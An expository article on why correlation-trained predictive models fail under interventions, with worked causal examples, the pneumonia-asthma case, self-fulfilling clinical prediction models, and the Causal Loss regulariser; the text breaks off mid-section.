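# Why models trained on correlations fail under interventions, and regularisers that push them toward interventional behaviour

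## Why a model fitted to correlations can fail under an intervention

A predictive model estimates one variable, the target, from others, the features. Analysts usually fit it to observational data, which are collected without interfering with the system, and the fitting procedure keeps whatever associations lower the error on those data. A feature and the target can be associated because one influences the other, in either direction, or because a third variable influences both. The source of an association does not affect its value for prediction until someone intervenes, which means deliberately changing how a variable gets its value. For example, a barometer reading predicts storms, but turning the needle by hand does not change the weather, so a forecast that relies on the needle will then be wrong.

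Econometricians were already working on this problem in the 1940s, and machine learning has inherited it. Many of the remedies researchers have proposed since then use a regulariser (or penalty), a weighted term added to the training loss that raises the loss more for some kinds of model than for others. Familiar regularisers penalise complicated models, while causal ones penalise models that show signs of relying on associations that an intervention would break. What counts as such a sign depends on exactly how a model fails without the penalty.

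### Structural causal models and two kinds of intervention

A structural causal model is the usual way to describe a system that somebody might intervene on. It is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it by four parts: background variables whose values come from outside the model, the variables of interest, one function for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Unlike an equation in algebra, each equation in the model has a direction, because it describes the mechanism that produces the variable on its left-hand side. That mechanism stays the same until somebody intervenes on it.

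Take a system with three variables:

X1 = noise

Y = X1 + N

X2 = Y + M

Here X1 and the noise terms N and M are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. X1 causes the target Y, and Y causes X2, giving the chain X1 → Y → X2. For example, X1 could be the amount of a virus that a patient inhaled, Y the severity of the illness and X2 the patient's temperature, each on a scale centred at zero.

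A hard intervention replaces a variable's normal mechanism, so that the variable no longer depends on its causes. Judea Pearl writes it do(X = x). For linear equations, *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) describes it as replacing the whole right-hand side of the variable's equation with a value that may be fixed or random. So do(X2 = 3) replaces the equation X2 = Y + M with X2 = 3 and leaves the other two equations alone. The average of Y is still 0, written E[Y | do(X2 = 3)] = 0. But among patients observed to have X2 = 3, the average of Y is 2, written E[Y | X2 = 3] = 2, because high temperatures usually come from severe illness.

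A shift intervention is milder because it adds something to a variable without removing the variable's dependence on its causes, so X2 = Y + M becomes X2 = Y + M + Z. For example, if a drug lowers every patient's temperature by one degree, sicker patients still run hotter than less sick ones. In genetics, the contrast is roughly between knocking a gene out and silencing it. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives knockout as its example of a hard intervention and silencing as its example of a soft one, a wider class that includes shifts.

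### Associational and interventional questions

Pearl (2018), *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about a system into three levels by the information needed to answer them. The lowest level holds associational questions, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease, which are answered with a conditional probability P(y | x). Next come interventional questions, such as whether a headache will go away if the patient takes aspirin, which are answered with P(y | do(x)). The top level holds counterfactual questions, about what would have happened in a case that has already turned out some other way. One of Pearl's examples is a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales records include earlier price rises, but those happened under particular market conditions, and customers may react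 differently to a rise that the shop imposes for reasons of its own.

The gap between the two lower levels can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these, 95% have hypertension, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the patients with hypertension and to 10% of the rest. Resistant patients who take the drug always survive, and non-resistant patients who take it always die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of non-resistant ones survive. In the records, 74% of treated patients survived, against 32% of untreated ones. Yet if everybody took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly gave it to people who were likely to live anyway.

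Resistance is a confounder in this example, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even when neither affects the other. Here the drug does have an effect, but the confounder hides its sign. The three-variable chain has no confounder. The problem there is that one feature is an effect of the target, so confounding is only one reason a good predictor can fail under intervention.

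Ordinary training answers the associational question. Its formal name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and it picks the model with the lowest average error on the training data:

minimise over f: (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Nothing in the formula represents how the examples were produced. Pearl argued in 2018 that changing the objective does not help, because a system that optimises some property of the observed data, and uses nothing outside those data, remains at the associational (observational) level however sophisticated the property is. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places supervised learning at that level. Pearl's argument also covers the usual guards against overfitting. They help a model do well on new examples from the same distribution, but an intervention produces examples from a different one.

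A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Training sets often already contain shifts because they combine several environments, meaning settings with their own data distributions, such as one hospital or one experimental condition. Plain ERM pools the environments and discards the labels that identify each example's environment. Some shifts have no natural description as an intervention. Richens and Everitt (2024) give selection bias as an example in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

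### Least squares on the three-variable example

With squared error and a linear model, ERM is ordinary least squares. Suppose that the training set is so large that sampling error plays no part. The variances are then 1 for X1, 2 for Y and 3 for X2. The covariance of X1 with Y is 1, that of X2 with Y is 2, and that of X1 with X2 is 1. The weights b1 and b2 that minimise the error solve

b1 + b2 = 1

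b1 + 3·b2 = 2

so both are 0.5. The prediction is 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, and its mean squared error is 0.5. Call the best predictor of the target that uses only the target's direct causes the causal predictor. In this system it is X1 itself, with an error of 1.0. Adding the effect X2 to the model therefore halves the error, and an analyst who compares the two on held-out observational data will choose the model with X2 every time.

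Now suppose someone sets X2 at random, keeping its old mean and its old variance of 3, though perhaps not the shape of its distribution. The error of the least-squares model is Y − 0.5·X1 − 0.5·X2, which equals 0.5·X1 + N − 0.5·X2. These three terms are now independent, with variances of 0.25, 1 and 0.75, so the mean squared error is 2.0. Ignoring both features and always guessing the mean of Y would give the same error. The causal predictor still has an error of 1.0, because the intervention changes nothing that it uses.

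The same few lines of algebra give the errors under other interventions.

| Situation | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | X1 alone | Always guess 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| X2 set at random, variance 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| X2 set at random, variance 12 | 4.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| X2 shifted by 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| X1 set at random, variance 9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Y shifted by 2 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

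Interventions on X1 harm neither model. A change in X1 passes through Y to X2 by the usual mechanisms, so the least-squares model keeps its advantage however large the change is. Interventions on X2 can increase the least-squares model's error without limit, because that error is 1.25 plus a quarter of the mean square of the new X2. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that least squares can have arbitrarily high error when the test data come from an intervention.

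Shifts do less harm to the least-squares model. With a shift Z on X2, its error is 0.5 plus a quarter of the mean square of Z, which stays below the causal predictor's 1.0 until that mean square passes 2. Keeping X2 in the model is therefore better if only small shifts are expected. In the last row of the table, where the change hits Y directly, the causal predictor does far worse than the model with the "spurious" feature. This is because X2 responds to the new Y and so carries information about the change, while X1 does not.

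This failure does not depend on the model being linear. If the noises are Gaussian, the average of Y given both features is exactly 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2. A neural network trained with squared error on enough observational data approaches this function, and more layers only bring it closer, so it has the same error of 2.0 once X2 is randomised.

### Decision trees

A decision tree divides the data by a sequence of yes-or-no questions about single features and predicts a constant in each final group (a leaf). The most common way to grow one is CART (Classification and Regression Trees). At each step, it tries every feature and threshold and takes the split that most reduces the squared error within the resulting groups. It is greedy, meaning that it chooses each split without evaluating the later splits it would allow.

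Klusowski (2020), in *Sparse learning with CART*, rewrote this rule in terms of correlation. A single split produces a step function of one feature, called a stump, with one constant on each side of the threshold. The reduction in squared error equals the variance of the target in the group times the squared correlation between the stump and the target. CART therefore picks the stump that correlates most strongly with the target, regardless of whether the feature causes the target or the target causes the feature.

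In the three-variable example, the squared correlation with Y is 4/6 (0.67) for X2 and 1/2 (0.50) for X1. For Gaussian variables, a stump's best threshold is the median, and its squared correlation with Y is 2/π (about 0.64) times that of the feature itself, so X2 still ranks above X1. The tree therefore splits on X2 first, which reduces the error from 2.0 to 1.15. Splitting on X1 would reduce it only to 1.36.

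Setting X2 at random then raises the stump's error even more than the linear model's. The stump still predicts about +0.92 or −0.92 from a feature that is now unrelated to Y, so its error rises to 2.85, well above the 2.0 from guessing the mean. The error of a stump on X1 would have stayed at 1.36. With further splits on both features, the tree approaches the average of Y given X1 and X2, and its error under the intervention approaches 2.0.

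Pruning does not fix this. CART prunes a large tree by minimising the training error plus a constant times the number of leaves. This favours the splits that lower the training error most, and in this example the first split on X2 lowers it most. Klusowski proves that pruned trees have good guarantees on new data, but only when those data come from the training distribution. The argument about splits also applies to classification trees with a binary target, because the squared-error criterion is then half the Gini impurity they use, and to random forests and boosted trees, which are ensembles of trees grown by splits of this kind.

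### Adding some interventional data

An obvious remedy is to collect interventional data, meaning data recorded while an intervention is in force, and add them to the training set. It does work in the end. Suppose that a share q of the examples is observational and that in the rest somebody has set X2 at random with variance 3. In the pooled data X1 and X2 keep their variances, but the covariances that involve X2 shrink in proportion to q. The least-squares weight on X2 becomes

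b2 = q / (3 − q²)

and the weight on X1 is 1 − q·b2.

| Interventional share | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Error, observational | Error, X2 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 1.64 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When 1% of the training data is interventional, the model hardly differs from one trained with none. Even when half is interventional, the model still puts a weight of 0.18 on X2, which has no influence on Y. The optimiser is working correctly. ERM minimises the average error over the pool, and when X2 helps predict Y in 99% of the pool, using it gives the lowest average error. Experiments usually cost more than logs of normal operation, so real training sets are likely to contain little interventional data, like those near the top of the table.

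A more flexible model does little better when only 1% of the data is interventional. With Gaussian noise, the best possible prediction from the pooled data is X1 + w·(X2 − X1)/2, where w is the probability that an example is observational, given its features. At 1% interventional data, w is close to 1 for all ordinary inputs, so the function is again nearly 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2. The Windmill experiment examines neural networks trained on such a mixture.

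A label showing whether somebody has intervened on X2 would solve the problem outright if the model had it both in training and in use. The model could then use both features in normal operation, with an error of 0.5, and drop X2 under an intervention, with an error of 1.0. Often the label is available only in training. Several regularisers therefore use it to shape the model during training, and the finished model runs without it.

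### When association and intervention agree

For some variables, observing a value and setting it lead to the same prediction. In the example, the average of Y given X1 = x is x, whether an observer found that value or an experimenter set it. The two cases match because X1 has no cause in common with Y and is not an effect of Y. A randomised trial creates this situation on purpose by assigning treatment at random, so neither a confounder nor the outcome can influence who gets it.

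Where nobody can randomise, adjustment sometimes does the job. Suppose that a set of observed variables Z accounts for every non-causal path between X and Y, a condition that Pearl calls the back-door criterion. The effect of X is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z), summed over the values z

and Pearl stresses that the right-hand side contains only quantities that one can estimate from passive records. The drug example shows how it works. Resistance is invisible, but doctors choose the treatment by looking at hypertension, so it is enough to adjust for hypertension. Among treated patients who have it, survival is 100%, and among treated patients who lack it, about 1.6%. Weighting these by the shares of the two groups in the whole population, 23.75% and 76.25%, gives 25%, which is the correct answer under do(X = 1). The records held it all along. But the choice of Z came from knowledge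 of how doctors prescribe, and the records alone could not have supplied it.

For prediction, the matching result concerns direct causes. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with the first formal statement that a model which predicts a target from its direct causes stays valid under interventions on any other covariates of the system. Rothenhäusler and colleagues put it as a worst-case problem for linear systems: among all weight vectors b, the causal coefficients minimise the largest error that any intervention on the features can produce,

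minimise over b: the maximum over interventions of E[(Y − b·X)²]

provided that the interventions can be arbitrarily strong and none of them touches Y. One can check this on the three-variable example in two steps. Any weight on X2 other than zero makes the worst case infinite, because somebody could set X2 to an enormous value. Once that weight is zero, any weight on X1 other than 1 makes the worst case infinite for the same reason. Only the causal predictor survives, with a worst case of 1.0.

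Both provisos matter. Without the second, the last row of the earlier table applies, and the causal predictor does much worse than the alternative. On the first proviso, Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that perturbations in practice are seldom arbitrarily large, and that exact protection against arbitrary ones reduces accuracy on ordinary and mildly disturbed data. In the example, this protection raises the error from 0.5 to 1.0. Whether real distribution shifts are severe enough to justify that is an empirical question.

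### What observational data cannot determine

The worst-case argument assumes that one knows which feature is the cause. Could a clever enough method find out from the observational data? In the Gaussian version of the example it could not. Consider a second system, with the arrows reversed:

X2 = noise with variance 3

Y = (2/3)·X2 + noise with variance 2/3

X1 = 0.5·Y + noise with variance 0.5

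All the variances and covariances are the same as in the original system, and for Gaussian variables with mean zero these fix the entire joint distribution, so no sample of X1, Y and X2, however large, can distinguish the two systems. But the systems respond differently to every intervention on a feature. In the reversed system X2 is the cause, and an analyst who keeps only X1, believing it to be the safe feature, will have an error of 3.0 once somebody sets X1 at random with its old variance. A causal predictor built on the wrong causal assumption can therefore do worse than both guessing the mean and plain least squares, which has an error of 1.0 in the same situation.

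Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this situation is the normal one. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers structural causal models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. It allows hidden common causes and assumes no knowledge of the graph. For almost every such model, the three levels of questions remain distinct. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. It follows that answering a question at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one.

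The result is stronger for the two lower levels, where every model has a counterpart with the same observational distribution but different answers to some interventional question. When the variables in the original model depend on one another, the proof builds a counterpart in which a single hidden variable causes all the others, so the correlations remain even though none of the original variables affects another. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) likewise finds that the observational distribution never determines all the interventional ones, and describes this as a precise form of the saying that correlation does not imply causation without assumptions.

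The missing information can be considerable. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) studies a family of systems with n variables in which, even with infinite observational data, describing the interventional answers takes on the order of n² more bits. This is a worst-case family, chosen to make the gap visible, so we can infer little from it about the size of the gap in an ordinary medical or commercial data set.

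The theorem rules out a regulariser that recovers interventional behaviour in general from a single observational distribution with no assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that causal inference is impossible. The adjustment formula recovers interventional behaviour from observational data, but requires an assumption about the graph. Data from several environments offer another way to do this, if the differences between the environments come from interventions. Without Gaussian noise, the twin above may not exist, since some assumptions about the form of the mechanisms make it possible to infer an arrow's direction from the data. For each penalty, one can therefore ask which assumptions or additional data supply the information that a single observational distribution lacks.

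Pearl went further in 2018 and wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before. The theorem does not settle whether this is true of large language models, because their training text includes people's reports of experiments and explanations of why things happen, and so is not a passive record of a single system. These models' causal reasoning is uneven on the benchmarks that *The Causal Description Gap* cites.

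### What a robust agent must have learned

The causal hierarchy theorem shows what data fail to determine. Richens and Everitt studied behaviour instead, asking what we can infer about an agent that already copes well with interventions, regardless of its architecture or training. An agent here is anything that observes some variables and makes a decision, including a classifier that outputs a label. An agent's regret in a given situation is how far its expected score falls below the best achievable there.

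A causal model describes the environment, and a score (the utility) depends on the agent's decision and some of the environment's variables. An intervention applies a fixed function to a variable's value, such as setting it to a constant, adding a constant to it, or flipping a yes to a no. Random mixtures of these interventions are also allowed. The agent is told which intervention has happened but cannot retrain. The set-up also assumes that the decision does not influence the environmental variables on which the score depends, which is true of ordinary prediction but not of driving a car, for example. Finally, it assumes that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise one fixed policy would always be best and the agent would have nothing to learn.

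Under these assumptions they prove that, for almost all environments, the optimal decisions under all such interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that influences the score. If the agent's regret is instead nonzero but at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, whose parameter errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to work out decisions with low regret.

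The proof by Richens and Everitt is constructive. They present the agent with a mixture of two interventions, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and vary p until the agent changes its decision. When the agent has no other inputs, its expected gain from one decision over another is a weighted average of the gains under the two interventions, so the value of p at which it switches gives their ratio. Enough of these switching points determine the parameters of the environment. Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, and measured how the error of the recovered model varied with the agent's regret.

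A method can yield low regret in every shifted setting only if its training data, or the assumptions it adds, are enough to identify the causal model. Richens and Everitt give the example of a label Y that causes a feature X. Without further assumptions, labelled examples from one setting do not show whether Y causes X or X causes Y, but unlabelled features from the shifted setting can in principle be used to determine this, because an intervention on Y changes the distribution of X only if Y causes X.

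However, this result requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, even those it never observes. Richens and Everitt expect only partial causal knowledge from an agent that is robust to fewer shifts. The result originally covered only decisions that don't affect the environment, but *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up on agents that pursue many goals in one fixed environment, concludes that coping with changes to the environment takes strictly more knowledge of it than coping with changes of goal.

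In the theorem, "has learned a causal model" means that one could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions across interventions. It does not mean that the network's weights contain a causal graph. Low regret also differs from low worst-case error. In the three-variable example, the causal predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error, but its regret in normal operation is 0.5 because it applies the same rule everywhere and ignores the useful X2. To have low regret throughout, a model would have to use X2 while the link from Y is intact and ignore X2 when an intervention cuts that link. This change in behaviour would reveal the arrow from Y to X2. A regulariser that succeeds in pushing a network towards one fixed, stable rule makes it safer under interventions on X2, but the theorem does not imply that the network has learned a causal model.

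## Pneumonia risk models that learned asthma was protective

In the three-variable example, the feature that fails under an intervention is an effect of the target. A cause of the target can also mislead a model if it acts partly through a treatment that the model has no record of. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, recounts a well-known case from a mid-1990s pneumonia project.

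The project's goal was to lower costs by sending fewer patients to hospital. A model would predict each patient's risk of dying, and doctors would admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. According to Caruana (2017), patients labelled "low risk" would have received antibiotics and been asked to call if they did not feel better.

### The data and the models

The main data set covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia at 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each record had 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included logistic regression, a small neural network, a probabilistic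 decision tree and a set of learned if-then rules.

For each of the eight models, they counted how many of the patients it predicted to survive had died. When the predicted survivors made up about 30% of the test patients, fewer than 1.5% of them had died, for every model. When the predicted survivors made up between 10% and 60% of the test patients, the share who had died differed by no more than one percentage point between models.

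In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used a second data set of 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home. They trained eleven models to predict death within 30 days, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The best neural network reached 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774.

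That gap probably overstates the network's advantage. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 with 1,200 training patients and did worse with 1,601, possibly because of how the procedure selected variables. A simple Bayesian classifier reached 0.854. On the main data set, Caruana and colleagues reported that the network led logistic regression by only about 0.02.

### How asthma came to look protective

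The rule learner was not the most accurate method, but people could read its rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than those without.

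The rule described the records correctly. Doctors regarded asthma as a danger sign, so they usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The care there worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The model's inputs included asthma but not intensive care, so the good outcomes appeared to come from the asthma. If the hospital had used the model to decide on admission, it would have sent asthmatic patients home because of their high survival rate, which depended on intensive care.

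Caruana and colleagues wrote this account twenty years after the project and gave no figures for how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or how many died. But their newer model, described below, found the same association in the main data set.

The causal graph has two paths from asthma to death:

asthma → death (raises the risk)

asthma → intensive care → death (lowers the risk)

A model that uses asthma but has no information about care estimates the sum of asthma's direct effect on survival and its effect through care. This requires no confounder, because asthma really did lead to fewer deaths under the old treatment policy through the way doctors responded to it. Using the model to decide admissions intervenes on care, since a patient's care then depends on the predicted risk instead of the doctors' alarm about asthma. The earlier result on direct causes does not apply here,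 because care is a direct cause of survival and the model leaves it out.

The following counts for 10,000 patients are invented. We assume that, within each group, the choice of care is unrelated to anything else that affects survival. The new policy gives ordinary care to patients with a predicted risk below 10% and leaves everyone else's care unchanged.

| Invented group | Death rate | Patients, old policy | Deaths, old policy | Patients, new policy | Deaths, new policy |
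|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 5% | 900 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 30% | 100 | 30 | 1,000 | 300 |
| No asthma, intensive care | 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 40 |
| No asthma, ordinary care | 12% | 8,000 | 960 | 8,000 | 960 |

Asthma raises the death rate under both kinds of care. Yet under the old policy, 7.5% of asthmatic patients die, against 11.1% of the others, and a model trained on asthma alone predicts exactly these rates. The hospital therefore moves all its asthmatic patients to ordinary care, where 30% of them die. Total deaths rise from 1,075 to 1,300.

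Retraining on the new records does not fix the problem. The updated model predicts a 30% risk for asthmatic patients. If the hospital responds by putting all of them in intensive care, 5% will die, and the next model will again predict a low risk for them. Each model is accurate under the policy that produced its training data but becomes wrong when the hospital changes that policy in response to its predictions.

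### What the researchers assumed

Ambrosino and colleagues warned that a model trained only on hospital patients, like theirs, assumes that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would do no worse at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997 and explained that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, which would be unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home. By Caruana and colleagues' account, asthmatic patients break this assumption.

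The second data set included outpatients, but the problem remained. At the threshold Cooper and colleagues examined in 2005, the best network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those 394 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had actually treated 280 patients at home, and five of those (1.8%) did. It thus seemed that doctors could use the network to treat more patients at home at no extra risk, and Cooper and colleagues estimated that this could save about $1.5 billion a year in American emergency departments.

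But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. The published counts imply that three of these 132 had a dire outcome (2.3%), against two of the 262 whom both the doctors and the network would have treated at home (0.8%). With so few dire outcomes, the difference is only weak evidence that the doctors had reasons for admitting the 132 that the network missed. In favour of the assumption, Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. That is a milder intervention, though, than using the prediction alone to decide where patients are treated.

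### Why the neural network stayed out of the clinic

The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the neural networks surely had too. The pattern is harder to remove from a network, where it is spread over many weights, than from a set of rules, where somebody can delete one line. Cooper and colleagues had already noted in 1997 how hard it is to inspect a trained network or add medical knowledge to it.

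Caruana and colleagues list some ways the researchers could have repaired the network for asthma: retraining it without asthmatic patients, removing the asthma feature, or relabelling asthmatic patients as if they had died. But the researchers worried about patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They therefore decided to go ahead only with models that people could understand, such as logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

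In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the main data set with a type of model that is both readable and accurate. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds the curves' values to get a risk score (the log odds of death). Their version, which also adds terms for some pairs of features, had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), the abstract of a talk, describes it as being as accurate as the best neural networks the project had trained on these data.

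The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time the pattern was visible in a graph. An expert can set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because every term averages zero over the training set, removing one leaves the average predicted risk roughly unchanged. In the other graphs, Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended investigating this before changing the terms.

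Somebody has to notice that a term is implausible before they can edit it. A reader who knows medicine will question the asthma graph, but a misleading term that looks reasonable will probably survive. When an expert redraws the asthma term, the new value comes from medical knowledge, not the data. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that this kind of outside information is necessary. Zeroing the asthma term after training is more reliable than dropping the feature and retraining, because the new model can recover part of the pattern from related features, such as wheezing and a count of the patient's diseases that includes asthma.

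### Accurate models that cause harm

Nobody deployed the pneumonia network, so it harmed no patients. Researchers have since studied what happens to a model's accuracy once doctors act on its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025, preprint 2023), by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, shows that a model can harm patients and still pass the usual checks.

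Their main example, also hypothetical, is a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate and reserves the treatment for patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped. They now die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUC stays the same or improves after deployment.

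The formal version has one yes-or-no feature, one treatment and an old policy of treating either everybody or nobody. The new policy treats only the patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the model harmful if some group does worse under the new policy than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if

AUC(new policy) ≥ AUC(old policy)

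They prove that when the treatment helps every group and goes to the patients with the better prognosis, the model is always self-fulfilling, regardless of how it performed on the old data. A change in AUC after deployment can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on the two policies.

| The model gives treatment to | Old policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
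| High-risk patients | Treat everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | Treat everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. The pneumonia plan is closest to the second row, if admission counts as the treatment, because every patient in the main data set had been in hospital. In the pneumonia case, a falling AUC would have revealed the harm, but only after the extra patients had died. With the invented counts above, the AUC of a model that uses only asthma drops from 0.52 to 0.42 after deployment.

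In simulations with treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models at ordinary effect sizes, some with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. They also considered calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it cannot have changed anyone's outcome. These results come from mathematics and simulation, with a single binary feature and a uniform old policy, so they prove that such harm is possible but don't measure how common it is.

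This can happen in many situations in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model used to decide who is offered ECMO, a scarce therapy in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Patients with a predicted survival below 10% do not receive it. If these include people who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer treats them with ECMO.

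Predictions that influence treatment make outcomes harder to learn from, even when they don't change those outcomes. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change what happens from those that change only how it happens. A patient who dies after doctors withdraw treatment might have died anyway, but nobody can tell from the record of the death. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from. It also suggests looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a predicted poor outcome, since their data come from a different treatment policy.

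### Information a regulariser would have needed

A hospital where asthma truly protects patients could have recorded the same findings and deaths, so no penalty computed from those records alone could have revealed the problem.

A record of treatment would have helped. In the invented hospital, a model that uses both asthma and care learns that asthmatic patients die at a rate of 5% in intensive care and 30% in ordinary care. The decision to withdraw intensive care depends on the second figure, which the model estimates correctly before the policy changes because 100 asthmatic patients had ordinary care under the old policy. The real hospital data, however, would have included no patients treated at home. Even with patients in every combination of asthma and treatment, the comparison is fair only if the records include whatever else guided the doctors' choice of treatment.

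The second pneumonia data set did record where patients were treated, and in 1997 Cooper and colleagues planned to use it to predict outcomes at home and in hospital separately. In the 2005 study, the best network was instead trained to predict the type of care and the use of intensive care as extra targets, along with length of stay and cost, which helped it learn better internal features. It still produced a single risk for each patient and could not estimate how that risk would change with the treatment.

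Another option is to add data from a hospital with a different treatment policy. Suppose that a second invented hospital has the same death rates as the first, 5% with intensive care and 30% without, but sends only 10% of its asthmatic patients to intensive care. Then 27.5% of them die, so asthma looks dangerous in this hospital and protective in the first. A regulariser that penalises such disagreements between environments would push the weight on asthma towards zero. This removes the dangerous rule but does no better than setting the weight to zero by hand, because no fixed weight on asthma is right in both hospitals. If the model also has the record of care, the penalty can favour a stable and correct rule, because the 5% and 30% rates hold in both hospitals.

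The second data set may have included patients treated under different policies. The team that collected it chose Pittsburgh and Boston as sites because earlier work suggested that doctors in the two areas managed patients differently. But Cooper and colleagues split the combined patients at random into training and test sets. Both sets therefore contained the same mixture of policies, so the test could not show what happens when the policy changes.

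## The Causal Loss: scoring predictions with a model of interventions

*The Causal Loss* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to transfer knowledge of a structural causal model to an ordinary neural network or decision tree. The method requires that somebody already knows the causal model, unlike in the pneumonia project, where nobody had a full causal model of the hospital and the records were not enough to build one. Data are simulated from the known model, with and without interventions, and a second model is fitted to them. This second model then scores the predictions of the network or tree during training.

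They call a function a causal loss if it measures

P(Ŷ | X, do(Z = z))

which is the probability that the causal model gives to a prediction Ŷ when the features are X and somebody has set Z to z. Despite the name, higher values are better. Willig and colleagues claim that training with this score lifts a model from the associational to the interventional level of Pearl's hierarchy.

### Sum-product networks

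The scorer must be fast because it has to produce a probability for every prediction at every training step. Exact calculations in an ordinary causal model can be very slow. *χSPN* (2024) notes that they are #P-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Willig and colleagues therefore use a sum-product network, which builds a joint distribution out of simple ones. As *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) explains, a product node multiplies the distributions below it, and a sum node takes a weighted mixture of them. The branches of a product node must cover different variables, and the branches of a sum node must cover the same variables.

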